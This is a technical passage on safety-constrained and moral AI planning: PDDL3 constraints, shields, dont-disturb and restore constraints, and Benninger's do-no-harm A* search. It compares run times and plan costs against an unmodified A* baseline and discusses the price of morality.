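"Never" is the simplest kind of rule about a whole plan. PDDL3, an extension of the planning language, also lets modellers require that something happens at some point, at most once, or only after something else. For example, a rule could say that a file may disappear only after it has been copied to tape. The rule in *SafeGen-LLM* that no block may ever stand on a fragile block is an "always" rule.

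Some compilers for these rules compute what must be true before each action for the rules to hold afterwards, and add that to the action's precondition. On the small board, the player then can't step onto a2 while the cat is there, so the search never produces a state with a dead cat.

The established compiler of this type must first create a copy of each action for every combination of objects. For an action that lifts a tower of two blocks, 100 blocks give 9,900 ordered pairs, each needing its own copy. *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues, 2025) presents two compilers that add the conditions to the general action instead. On domains from the latest International Planning Competition, their rewritten tasks were orders of magnitude smaller than those from compilers that make the copies, and a leading planner performed about as well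 on them as on the larger tasks.

Bonassi, De Giacomo and colleagues (2024), in *Shielded FOND*, extend such rules to actions with uncertain outcomes, such as a robot that may spill the coffee it is delivering. They call a rule that has to hold at every step a shield. One shield requires a cleaning robot to keep at least two levels of battery charge, and another forbids it to leave a room before the room is clean. They compared three ways of rewriting the task:

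- Treating the shield as part of the goal solved 31 of 56 tasks, because the planner kept exploring after the shield had already failed.
- Blocking all further actions once the shield has failed solved 52.
- Blocking any action that might make the shield fail solved 47. It usually led to the fewest expansions, but it added thousands of auxiliary definitions to the task, which made each one slower.

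So looking ahead is not always worthwhile, at least when the planner can freely undo a bad step in its search. Bonassi and colleagues point out that an agent that plans while acting cannot undo a step it has already carried out. Such an agent therefore needs the third method.

Unlike do-no-harm, a shield rules out harm even if the agent later repairs it, and regardless of what would have happened if the agent had done less. A shield against train crashes would therefore reject every plan in Benninger's Problems 2 and 4.

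### Safe and tidy agents

Weld and Etzioni distinguish harm that must never happen from harm that the agent may cause and then clean up. For the first kind, they use a constraint called dont-disturb, which contains a sentence that no action may make false. For example, to keep the agent from deleting irreplaceable files to free disk space, the sentence is that every file is either on tape or still on the disk.

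While it builds a plan, their planner compares each new action with each constraint. Suppose it considers deleting the file paper.tex, which is not on tape. The deletion would make the sentence false, so the planner has to choose one of four responses:

- To disavow the effect is to point out that it was already true at the start. That fails here, because the file exists.
- To confront the threat is to make sure that a conditional effect does not occur. If a deletion command erased only unlocked files, for example, the planner could first lock the file. But in this case the effect is unconditional.
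- To evade the threat is to keep the sentence true in another way. The planner can copy the file to tape before deleting it.
- To refuse is to leave the action out and look for another way to reach the goal.

If every way of freeing the disk space would destroy files without a backup, the agent should turn down the request.

A second constraint, restore, covers lesser harms. It requires a sentence that was true at the start to be true again at the end. For example, an agent that decompresses old mail files to search them should compress them afterwards. The planner first finds a safe plan for the user's goal, then adds a clean-up goal for each mess the plan makes, and drops any clean-up goal it cannot achieve. It does not go back and choose a cleaner way to reach the main goal, so if two actions would work and only one leaves a permanent mess, it may choose that one. Weld and Etzioni expected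 this to be rare because most actions in kitchens and on computers are reversible. They say the problem did not come up in the cases they investigated, but they report no systematic test.

The safety constraint overrides the user's orders, and those orders override the tidiness constraint. If the user asks for something that leaves a file uncompressed, the agent does it. Do-no-harm has only one rank, so if a modeller marks an uncompressed file as harmful, it rules out a plan just as a death would.

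Weld and Etzioni judge harm against the initial state. In their world, nothing changes unless the agent acts, so the initial state is also how things would end if the agent did nothing, and a restore constraint without the exception for orders amounts to the empty-plan test. With trains, the two standards can differ, because doing nothing may lead to a crash that is not part of the initial state.

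This table compares four standards. For the third case, it applies the formal definition of dont-disturb literally, although Weld and Etzioni did not have exogenous events in mind.

| What happens | No harm at the end | Avoid condition | dont-disturb | Do-no-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A robot turns a patient's oxygen off and on again | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| A robot closes a leaking gas valve and reopens it | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
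| A train crashes whatever the player does | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Gas is leaking, and a robot leaves the valve alone | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |

The advantage of dont-disturb is speed. Comparing an action with a constraint takes time proportional to the action's number of effects times the length of the constraint, whereas the full do-no-harm check is co-NP-complete. Weld and Etzioni also considered giving the agent a utility function but decided against it because the planner might then have to examine every plan to find the best one.

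They did not claim to have covered every kind of harm. An agent also does harm when it wastes a valuable resource, but some tasks have to use resources up, as making an omelette uses eggs, and they had no efficient way to find the plan that uses the least. They were also wary of having the agent stop people from harming themselves, because they guessed users would find this extremely annoying.

### Changing the search

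None of these methods can express do-no-harm exactly when some of the harm would happen anyway. Benninger therefore changed the formula by which A* ranks states to

f(n) = g(n) + w · g_moral(n) + h(n),

where g_moral measures avoidable harm and the weight *w* says how heavily it counts. To compute g_moral for a state, the program takes the plan that led there and simulates its sub-plans. For each sub-plan, it counts the harmful facts in the state that the sub-plan would have avoided. The largest of these counts is g_moral.

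On the small board, the state in which the player has just stepped on the cat has g = 1 and h = 2. Its g_moral is 1 because the cat would be alive if the player had stayed put. With *w* = 10, its f is 13. The state with the player on b1 has f = 5, so the search goes along the bottom row.

Unlike a fixed penalty for killing the cat, this penalty disappears when the harm does, and it never applies to harm that all the sub-plans share. It also affects only the order of the search. Every plan that reaches the goal still has to pass the do-no-harm check, so a weight that is too small slows the search but doesn't lead to a plan that kills the cat. In Problem 3, a weight of 10 gives the shortest fatal plan an f-value of 15, well below 22. The search may reach that plan first, but then rejects it and continues.

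Computing g_moral takes the most work, and Benninger tried several ways to do it. The exact version goes through all the sub-plans for every new state. The early-abort version stops at the first sub-plan that avoids any harm, so g_moral is either 0 or 1. Benninger combined this version with a weight of 1,000, far above the cost of any plan on his boards. In effect, the search then goes through all the states without avoidable harm before it looks at any others.

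The recursive version avoids simulating every sub-plan from the beginning. For each state, it stores the outcomes of all the sub-plans so far. When the plan grows by one action, the program updates each stored outcome twice, once with the new action and once with a pause in its place. For a plan with 22 actions, the recursive version takes 4.2 million steps, one for each sub-plan, instead of about 92 million. However, it uses more memory, because the number of stored outcomes doubles with every action.

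The approximate version skips the sub-plans and counts all the harmful facts in the state, avoidable or not. In Problem 3, this gives the exact answer because only the player can hurt the cat. In Problem 4, it is wrong for almost every state because it counts the unavoidable crash, but the error is the same everywhere, so the search order doesn't change. The approximation could mislead on a board where a crash will happen unless the player prevents it. It would favour plans that prevent the crash, although do-no-harm treats letting it happen as equally acceptable.

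Verification-only search, a simple version that does not use g_moral, was often faster than the exact calculation.

### Why harmful states stay in the queue

A planner with an avoid condition discards harmful states. Benninger's search only postpones exploring them, because a later action may undo the harm. If it discarded the state in which the nursing robot has switched off the oxygen, it would lose the permissible plan for changing the bottle. Benninger points out that if do-no-harm did not tolerate temporary harm, the search could discard these states and would probably be much faster.

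Even under the present definition, a planner could in many cases discard a state as soon as harm occurs. Suppose a plan has killed the cat, and some sub-plan would have left it alive. However the agent continues, the death counts as avoidable, because the agent could have followed that sub-plan and then done nothing. If no action or event can bring the cat back, every continuation is impermissible, so the planner loses no permissible plans by discarding the state. A program can recognise such harms by checking that nothing in the task has "cat = alive" as an effect. On Benninger's boards, dead cats and crashed trains are both permanent, so his search could have discarded these states. Verification-only search would then have had to reject fewer plans that differ only in what the player does after the cat is dead.

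Temporary harm is also why the search may return a suboptimal plan. Suppose the nursing robot can change the bottle in four steps, with the oxygen off for a while, or in six steps by connecting a spare bottle first. Both plans are permissible. With *w* = 10, every state with the oxygen off has an f-value above 10, so the search finishes the six-step plan before it returns to the four-step one. None of Benninger's four tasks contains avoidable harm that the player can undo, which helps explain why his program found the optimal permissible plans there.

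Benninger also offers a proof that the search always finds a permissible plan if one exists, but it relies on the corresponding guarantee for A*, which may not hold here. A* normally keeps only one route to each state, because how the agent got there makes no difference to an ordinary goal, but it does matter for do-no-harm. A robot that closes and reopens a leaking valve ends up in the same state as one that waits for two steps, but only the second robot's plan is permissible. If the search keeps the first route and drops the second as a duplicate, it can miss a permissible plan. Benninger does not mention this case in the proof. The problem cannot arise in tasks where doing nothing leads to no harm, since the final state alone then determines whether a plan is permissible.

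### When a language model writes the task

All these methods need somebody to say what counts as harm. Language models now write planning tasks and might also define harm, but they have trouble even with restrictions that the user states outright. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) adds a one-sentence restriction to standard planning problems, for instance that the agent must not perform a certain action with two particular objects. The reference solution for that example adds one line to the problem file, marking the pair as not allowed. Adding such a sentence consistently halved the models' performance.

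Users often don't mention the dangers of what they ask for. *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* (2025) tests whether models that turn a command into PDDL also recognise the physical hazards it implies. Running a planner on the PDDL shows whether the task has an executable plan, but this is weak evidence that the plan is safe, because leaving out a restriction makes the task easier to solve.

Other projects supply the restrictions and train the model to obey them. *SLoSa* (2026) trains a small language model to plan for robots under PDDL3 constraints. A separate program checks the plans in a fixed order and checks safety only if the plan is complete and executable. A plan that fails an earlier check never counts as a safety violation, so a low number of violations may mean that a model produces few executable plans.

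*Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) splits the work of writing ethical rules for a planner between a language model and a user. The user uploads a planning task and names some principles, such as beneficence or privacy. The model drafts specific rules and explains them, and the user corrects the rules and rates the importance of each moral feature from 1 to 5. The model then writes the rules as code, the user reviews the code, and another program converts it into action costs for the Fast Downward planner. The user sees two plans side by side, one made with the rules and one without.

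In an earlier test of the method with one open model, 82.2% of attempts to generate code succeeded, which Zhong and colleagues call unexceptional. Users also need to know PDDL, and many experts in elderly care or firefighting, two of the system's example domains, do not. And because the rules are turned into costs, the planner can still choose a plan that breaks a rule if doing so lowers other costs enough. The user may want this when a car takes an unauthorised shortcut to get a patient to hospital, but it means the planner isn't guaranteed to follow any particular rule.

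## What does an unmodified planner measure as a baseline?

A side-by-side comparison like the one Zhong and colleagues offer users can also measure how much a moral component slows planning. If a moral planner takes ten minutes to solve a Sokoban board, the board may be hard or the moral check may be slow, and we can't tell which from the time alone. If an unmodified planner solves the same board in a second, the moral requirement probably accounts for the difference.

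When researchers use the unmodified planner as a baseline, they run it only for comparison. Its plan may kill the cat, but nobody has to carry out the plan. Benninger ran ordinary A* this way alongside five versions of his moral planner.

### One file for both planners

The comparison works only if both programs read the same task. Benninger made this possible by marking harmful facts with ordinary yes-or-no symbols and writing the trains as actions. For this to work, a task has to meet four conditions:

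- At most one exogenous event happens at each time step.
- When an event is due, the agent can do nothing else.
- At every other time step the agent can wait, which only moves the clock on.
- The goal requires a time later than the last event.

Under the first condition, two trains that run at the same time would have to become a single event or run one step apart. The moral planner needs the waiting action to fill gaps in sub-plans, and an ordinary planner can use it to let a train pass. The last condition keeps a plan from ending before a train arrives.

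The clock makes the task larger for both planners, since even waiting leads to a new state. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of the moral check fairly well, but it doesn't measure how much the modelling itself slows planning. Someone who didn't care about trains could omit them and the clock, and would probably get an even faster planner.

### Plan cost, expansions and search time

A moral component can increase plan cost, the number of expansions and search time, and each needs to be measured separately. Plan cost is the total cost of the actions the agent takes. On Benninger's four boards, the permissible plans had costs 2, 2, 17 and 17 higher than the plans from A*. The number of expansions measures how much the planner searched, regardless of the computer it ran on. Search time also depends on the computer and on how much work the planner does for each state.

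On Problem 1 with the FF heuristic, the exact, early-abort, recursive and approximate versions of the moral search all returned a plan of cost 10 after 177 expansions, but their search times were 0.429, 0.015, 5.217 and 0.011 seconds respectively. The recursive version took over 400 times as long as the approximate one to expand the same number of states, so the difference must come from how each version calculates avoidable harm. Benninger thinks the recursive version is slow partly because it updates its stored outcomes even in states that contain no harm, where the others stop at once.

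These are the expansions and search times for ordinary A* and the two moral versions that finished every run within the one-hour limit:

| Problem and heuristic | A* | Verification-only search | Approximate version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, FF | 172 in 0.006 s | 246 in 0.010 s | 177 in 0.011 s |
| 1, blind | 235 in 0.001 s | 388 in 0.002 s | 313 in 0.008 s |
| 2, FF | 12 in 0.001 s | 134 in 0.040 s | 53 in 0.039 s |
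| 2, blind | 102 in 0.001 s | 148 in 0.035 s | 114 in 0.037 s |
| 3, FF | 19 in 0.003 s | 3,737 in 0.629 s | 805 in 0.213 s |
| 3, blind | 47 in 0.001 s | 10,672 in 0.216 s | 3,820 in 0.168 s |
| 4, FF | 18 in 0.003 s | 10,656 in 808.73 s | 2,112 in 775.39 s |
| 4, blind | 53 in 0.001 s | 26,330 in 851.09 s | 9,553 in 743.72 s |

### Problem 3: a longer search

On Problem 3 with the FF heuristic, verification-only search took about 210 times as long as A* and made about 197 times as many expansions. Each expansion took roughly 0.16 milliseconds in A* and 0.17 in verification-only search, so almost all of the slowdown comes from the extra expansions.

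The moral check itself added very little computation, although the search ran it on 1,778 plans. In each of the 1,777 rejected plans, the player had killed the cat, and one simulation of the empty plan was enough to show that the cat could have lived. The accepted plan ends without any harmful fact, so it passed without the check examining its sub-plans.

### Problem 4: a single long check

Problem 4 adds an unavoidable crash to the same board. Verification-only search needed about three times as many expansions there as on Problem 3 but took nearly 1,300 times as long, averaging 76 milliseconds per expansion.

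The average is misleading because the expansions account for little of the time. At the pace of Problem 3, all 10,656 would have taken less than two seconds. The approximate version is better evidence, since it made a fifth as many expansions and produced only one plan that reached the goal, but still took 775 seconds. Both versions must have spent nearly all their time checking the plan they finally accepted.

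That plan has 22 actions and ends with a crashed train. To accept it, the program has to confirm that the train crashes in all 2^22 (about 4.2 million) sub-plans. The accepted plan for Problem 3 is just as long, but it ends without harm and needs no such check.

The times for Problem 2 support this explanation. If simulating one sub-plan of an n-action plan takes n steps, the full check takes

n × 2^n steps.

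For 22 actions this is about 92 million steps, so 775 seconds is 8.4 microseconds per step. The accepted plan for Problem 2 has nine actions and also ends with an unavoidable crash. The formula gives 4,608 steps for it, which at the same pace would take 0.039 seconds, the same time the approximate version took. The match is this close partly by luck, since the measured time also includes the search.

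At that pace, a plan of 24 actions with an unavoidable harm would take about 56 minutes to check, and a plan of 25 actions almost two hours. Faster hardware would raise the limit by only a few actions, because each added action more than doubles the work.

The check rejects plans quickly but takes long to accept them, which fits the co-NP-completeness result of Lindner and colleagues. In Benninger's tests, the empty plan was usually enough to reject a plan at once. Rejections would also be slow on a board with many plans like the one for the gas valve, where the harm returns after the agent has removed it.

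### A second baseline

A comparison with ordinary A* can show that a moral planner is slow, but not whether its special search method helps. On Problem 3 with the FF heuristic, the early-abort version, which steers the search away from avoidable harm, took 0.254 seconds, about 85 times as long as A*. Verification-only search, which has no steering, took 0.629 seconds, so steering made the search for a permissible plan about two and a half times as fast.

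With the blind heuristic, the steering still cut expansions from 10,672 to 3,820, but the search took 0.321 seconds instead of 0.216 because the extra work per state took more time than the reduction in expansions saved. On Problem 4, the early-abort version did not finish within an hour, while verification-only search took about 14 minutes.

The exact, early-abort and recursive versions calculate avoidable harm from sub-plans during the search. Verification-only search beat all three in seven of the eight runs. The A* column alone doesn't show this, so verification-only search is a necessary second baseline.

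Benninger's explanation is that the versions with steering also check unfinished plans. On Problem 4 nearly every state contains the crash, so every unfinished plan that has done no avoidable harm needs its own full check. He calculates that even with a perfect heuristic, the early-abort version would have to go through 8,388,606 sub-plans, which would take about 25 minutes at 8.4 microseconds per step. The approximate version avoids this work because, until it has a plan that reaches the goal, it only counts harmful facts.

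### The baseline solves an easier problem

A* finds a five-action plan for Problem 3, while a moral planner has to find one with 22 actions. Longer plans usually need more search, whether or not morality is what makes them longer. If Benninger had put a wall where the cat sits, an ordinary planner would also have had to take the longer route. Part of the 210-fold slowdown therefore comes from solving a harder puzzle.

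The exact version can also need less search than A*. On Problem 2 with the blind heuristic, it found its nine-action plan after 78 expansions, while A* took 102 to find a seven-action plan. The exact version presumably saved expansions by putting off states in which the cat is dead. So the baseline isn't a reliable lower limit on how much search a task needs.

The permissible plan's extra length depends on the board. In Problem 1 the last train passes at step 7, so no planner can finish early, and A* needed 172 expansions with the FF heuristic, almost as many as the approximate version's 177.

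A fairer baseline for computing time is an ordinary planner whose goal forbids the harm. It has to find the same kind of plan as the moral planner but doesn't have to compare the plan with its sub-plans. Benninger did not run this comparison, though his figures allow a rough estimate for Problem 3.

With the FF heuristic and "cat = alive" in the goal, an ordinary planner would search only states where the cat is alive, and its estimates for those states should not change. The early-abort and approximate versions probably did the same, since both expanded 805 states despite using very different weights. At A*'s speed, expanding 805 states takes about 0.13 seconds. Verification-only search takes about five times as long, and the approximate version takes less than twice as long.

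With the blind heuristic, the new goal would help much less, because A* would keep exploring what the player can do after killing the cat. It would probably expand about as many states as verification-only search, which expanded over 10,000. The approximate version expanded only 3,820, so in that case the moral component might make planning faster.

On Problem 4, where the goal can rule out only the cat's death, an ordinary planner would probably find a 22-action plan in less than a second. If so, the approximate version spent most of its 13 minutes confirming that no sub-plan avoids the crash.

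### Times of a few milliseconds

The times for A* run from 0.001 to 0.006 seconds. Benninger rounds them to the nearest millisecond, so an entry of 0.001 could mean anything between 0.0005 and 0.0015 seconds. On Problem 3 with the blind heuristic, verification-only search could therefore be anywhere from 144 to 432 times as slow as A*. The ratio of expansions, 227, is a more reliable comparison here.

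Planning competitions avoid such ratios. Fišer and Pommerening (2023), in *International Planning Competition 2023 Classical Tracks*, describe a speed contest in which a planner that solved a task in *t* seconds scored

1 − log(t) / log(300),

with full marks for anything solved in the first second. A planner that took 17 seconds scored about one half, and one that took 300 seconds scored nothing. By this rule A* and verification-only search would both get full marks on Problems 1 to 3, and the 210-fold slowdown would vanish. On Problem 4, A* would get full marks and verification-only search none. For someone waiting for a plan this is a reasonable verdict, because nobody notices the difference between 3 milliseconds and 629. For predicting what happens on larger boards, the ratio is more useful.

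### The time before the search starts

Benninger's table gives only search times. Fast Downward first translates the PDDL file, which took 0.07 seconds on his board with two crates. If Problem 3 took no longer to translate, the whole run would take about 0.07 seconds with A* and 0.70 seconds with verification-only search, a tenfold slowdown instead of a 210-fold one. The real difference may be smaller still, because Problem 3 has a larger board that could take longer to translate.

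With the rewritten actions, translating the board with two crates took 32.9 seconds, and Benninger expected translation to take several hours per run for the harder problems. Only the moral check needs the rewritten actions. If both planners read the rewritten file, both have the same delay, so the difference between their times doesn't include it. The difference would include the delay only if the baseline read the original file.

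The delay is also specific to Fast Downward. Iterated Width, the other classical planner that Benninger tried, took about 0.008 seconds with either version of the actions. Such differences between planners are an old problem in planning research. *A Critical Assessment of Benchmark Comparison in Planning* (Howe and Dahlman, 2011) examined eight assumptions behind the comparisons that became common after the first planning competitions. Two of these were that small changes in how a task is written make no difference or affect all planners equally, and that a sample of tasks does not favour some general-purpose planners over others. Howe and Dahlman drew on earlier studies and ran 13 planners, some of them versions of the same program, on 2,057 tasks. They found that most of the assumptions lacked support and that the planners reacted differently to the same change.

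### Which ordinary planner?

There is no single measure of how hard "the same task without the moral component" is, because ordinary planners differ so much. Fišer and Pommerening's results include several standard planners as baselines. In the contest for optimal planners, a baseline with the blind heuristic solved 50 tasks, and one with the more elaborate LM-cut heuristic solved 34. A new planner that solved 40 would have looked good or poor depending on which baseline it was compared with.

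The ranking also changes with the kind of task. For *Planner Museum* (2026), Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues got 29 planners from 25 years of competitions to run on modern computers and tested them on 42 domains. Levitron, from 2023, solved 953 tasks, and System R, from 2000, solved 269. But in the Scanalyzer domain, System R solved all 30 tasks, while almost no other planner solved more than 20. Lequen and colleagues also had to use larger tasks than the original competitions did, because many of the original tasks were too easy to show differences between modern planners. Benninger's boards are also too easy for A*, which solves each in a few milliseconds.

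He avoided part of this problem by building the moral planner into Fast Downward and comparing it with A* under the same two heuristics. A different planner as the baseline would have mixed the overhead of moral planning with every other difference between the programs. His moral versions use a modified form of Fast Downward's lazy search, which calculates a state's heuristic value only when it takes the state from the queue. He doesn't say whether ordinary A* ran on the same search code. The nearly equal times per expansion on Problem 3 suggest that any difference was small.

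### When there is no plan to time

A moral planner can be right to return no plan. In the trolley task, an unmodified planner soon returns a plan to pull the lever, but a moral planner has to examine every way of reaching the goal before it can report that none is permissible. Counting solved tasks would treat this correct answer as a failure, and comparing run times would set the time to find a plan against the time to prove that no permissible plan exists.

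The sensible remedy is to report the two kinds of task separately, as Steinmetz and colleagues did with their solvable and unsolvable tasks. An unmodified planner can't serve as a baseline for the unsolvable tasks because it ignores harm and finds plans for them. Verification-only search still can, since it also has to rule out every plan. All four of Benninger's boards have a permissible plan, so his tests don't measure how long it takes to prove that none exists.

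### The price of morality

Ordinary A* remains the right comparison for plan cost, though not for computing time. On Problem 3, sparing the cat raises the plan cost from 5 to 22. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021) generalise this measure in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*. Their agents act under uncertainty, so a solution is a policy, which chooses an action for every state. The value V(s) of a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from state s onwards, with later rewards counting for less.

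They compare the best policy that obeys the moral rule with the best policy overall. The price of morality is the largest gap between the two over all states:

ψ = max over s of |V_moral(s) − V_amoral(s)|.

On the small Sokoban board with the cat on a2, sparing the cat takes two extra moves if the player stands on a1, and none from any other square. With plan costs in place of expected rewards, the price is 2, the largest of these differences. Benninger's cost differences cover only the player's starting square, so the largest difference on his boards could be higher.

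Svegliato and colleagues tested the measure on a simulated car that has to cross a city quickly. The car could drive at the speed limit, or 10 miles per hour above or below it. These are the prices for three journeys, as a percentage of the value of the best policy without a moral rule:

| Rule for the car | Journey 1 | Journey 2 | Journey 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never exceed the speed limit | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
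| Also drive below the limit among many pedestrians | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Also avoid highways and certain crowded places | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

The last rule causes three times as much loss on the second journey as on the third, so the loss from a moral rule depends on the task. The same is true of Benninger's boards, where sparing the cat takes two extra moves in Problem 2 and 17 in Problem 3. Svegliato and colleagues also tried a rule that tolerates some neglect of duties. Tripling the tolerance reduced the loss on the first journey from 16.07% to 7.91%.

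An earlier paper by the same group, *An Integrated Approach to Moral Autonomous Systems* (2020), has an example closer to Sokoban. A robot crosses a library on a grid of squares and takes a longer path to avoid being too loud or too close to people. The price of morality in this example is 15.2%.

These percentages measure lost value, not computing time. Svegliato and colleagues separately give upper limits on the number of operations each rule requires. A ban on certain states, for example, needs at most two operations for every combination of a state, an action and a forbidden state. The number of states can double with every yes-or-no variable in the task, so this may not be far less work than going through 2^n sub-plans. If no policy satisfies the rule, the lost value is undefined because there is no value to subtract. Svegliato and colleagues call such a system unrealizable and advise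 developers to reconsider its moral implications, and to change the model or the moral information only if that seems safe.

A small loss of performance relative to the unmodified planner doesn't show how much harm the rule prevents, so it isn't enough to recommend a method. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on programs that learn from rewards under safety limits, includes a learner without any safety limit as a baseline. On a standard set of simulated tasks, it first checks which methods keep within the safety limit, then compares rewards only among those. Ranking Benninger's results the same way would eliminate A*, which was fastest in every run, because none of its four plans is permissible. Among the remaining methods, the approximate version would rank first, with the fastest time in five of the eight runs, against three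 for verification-only search.
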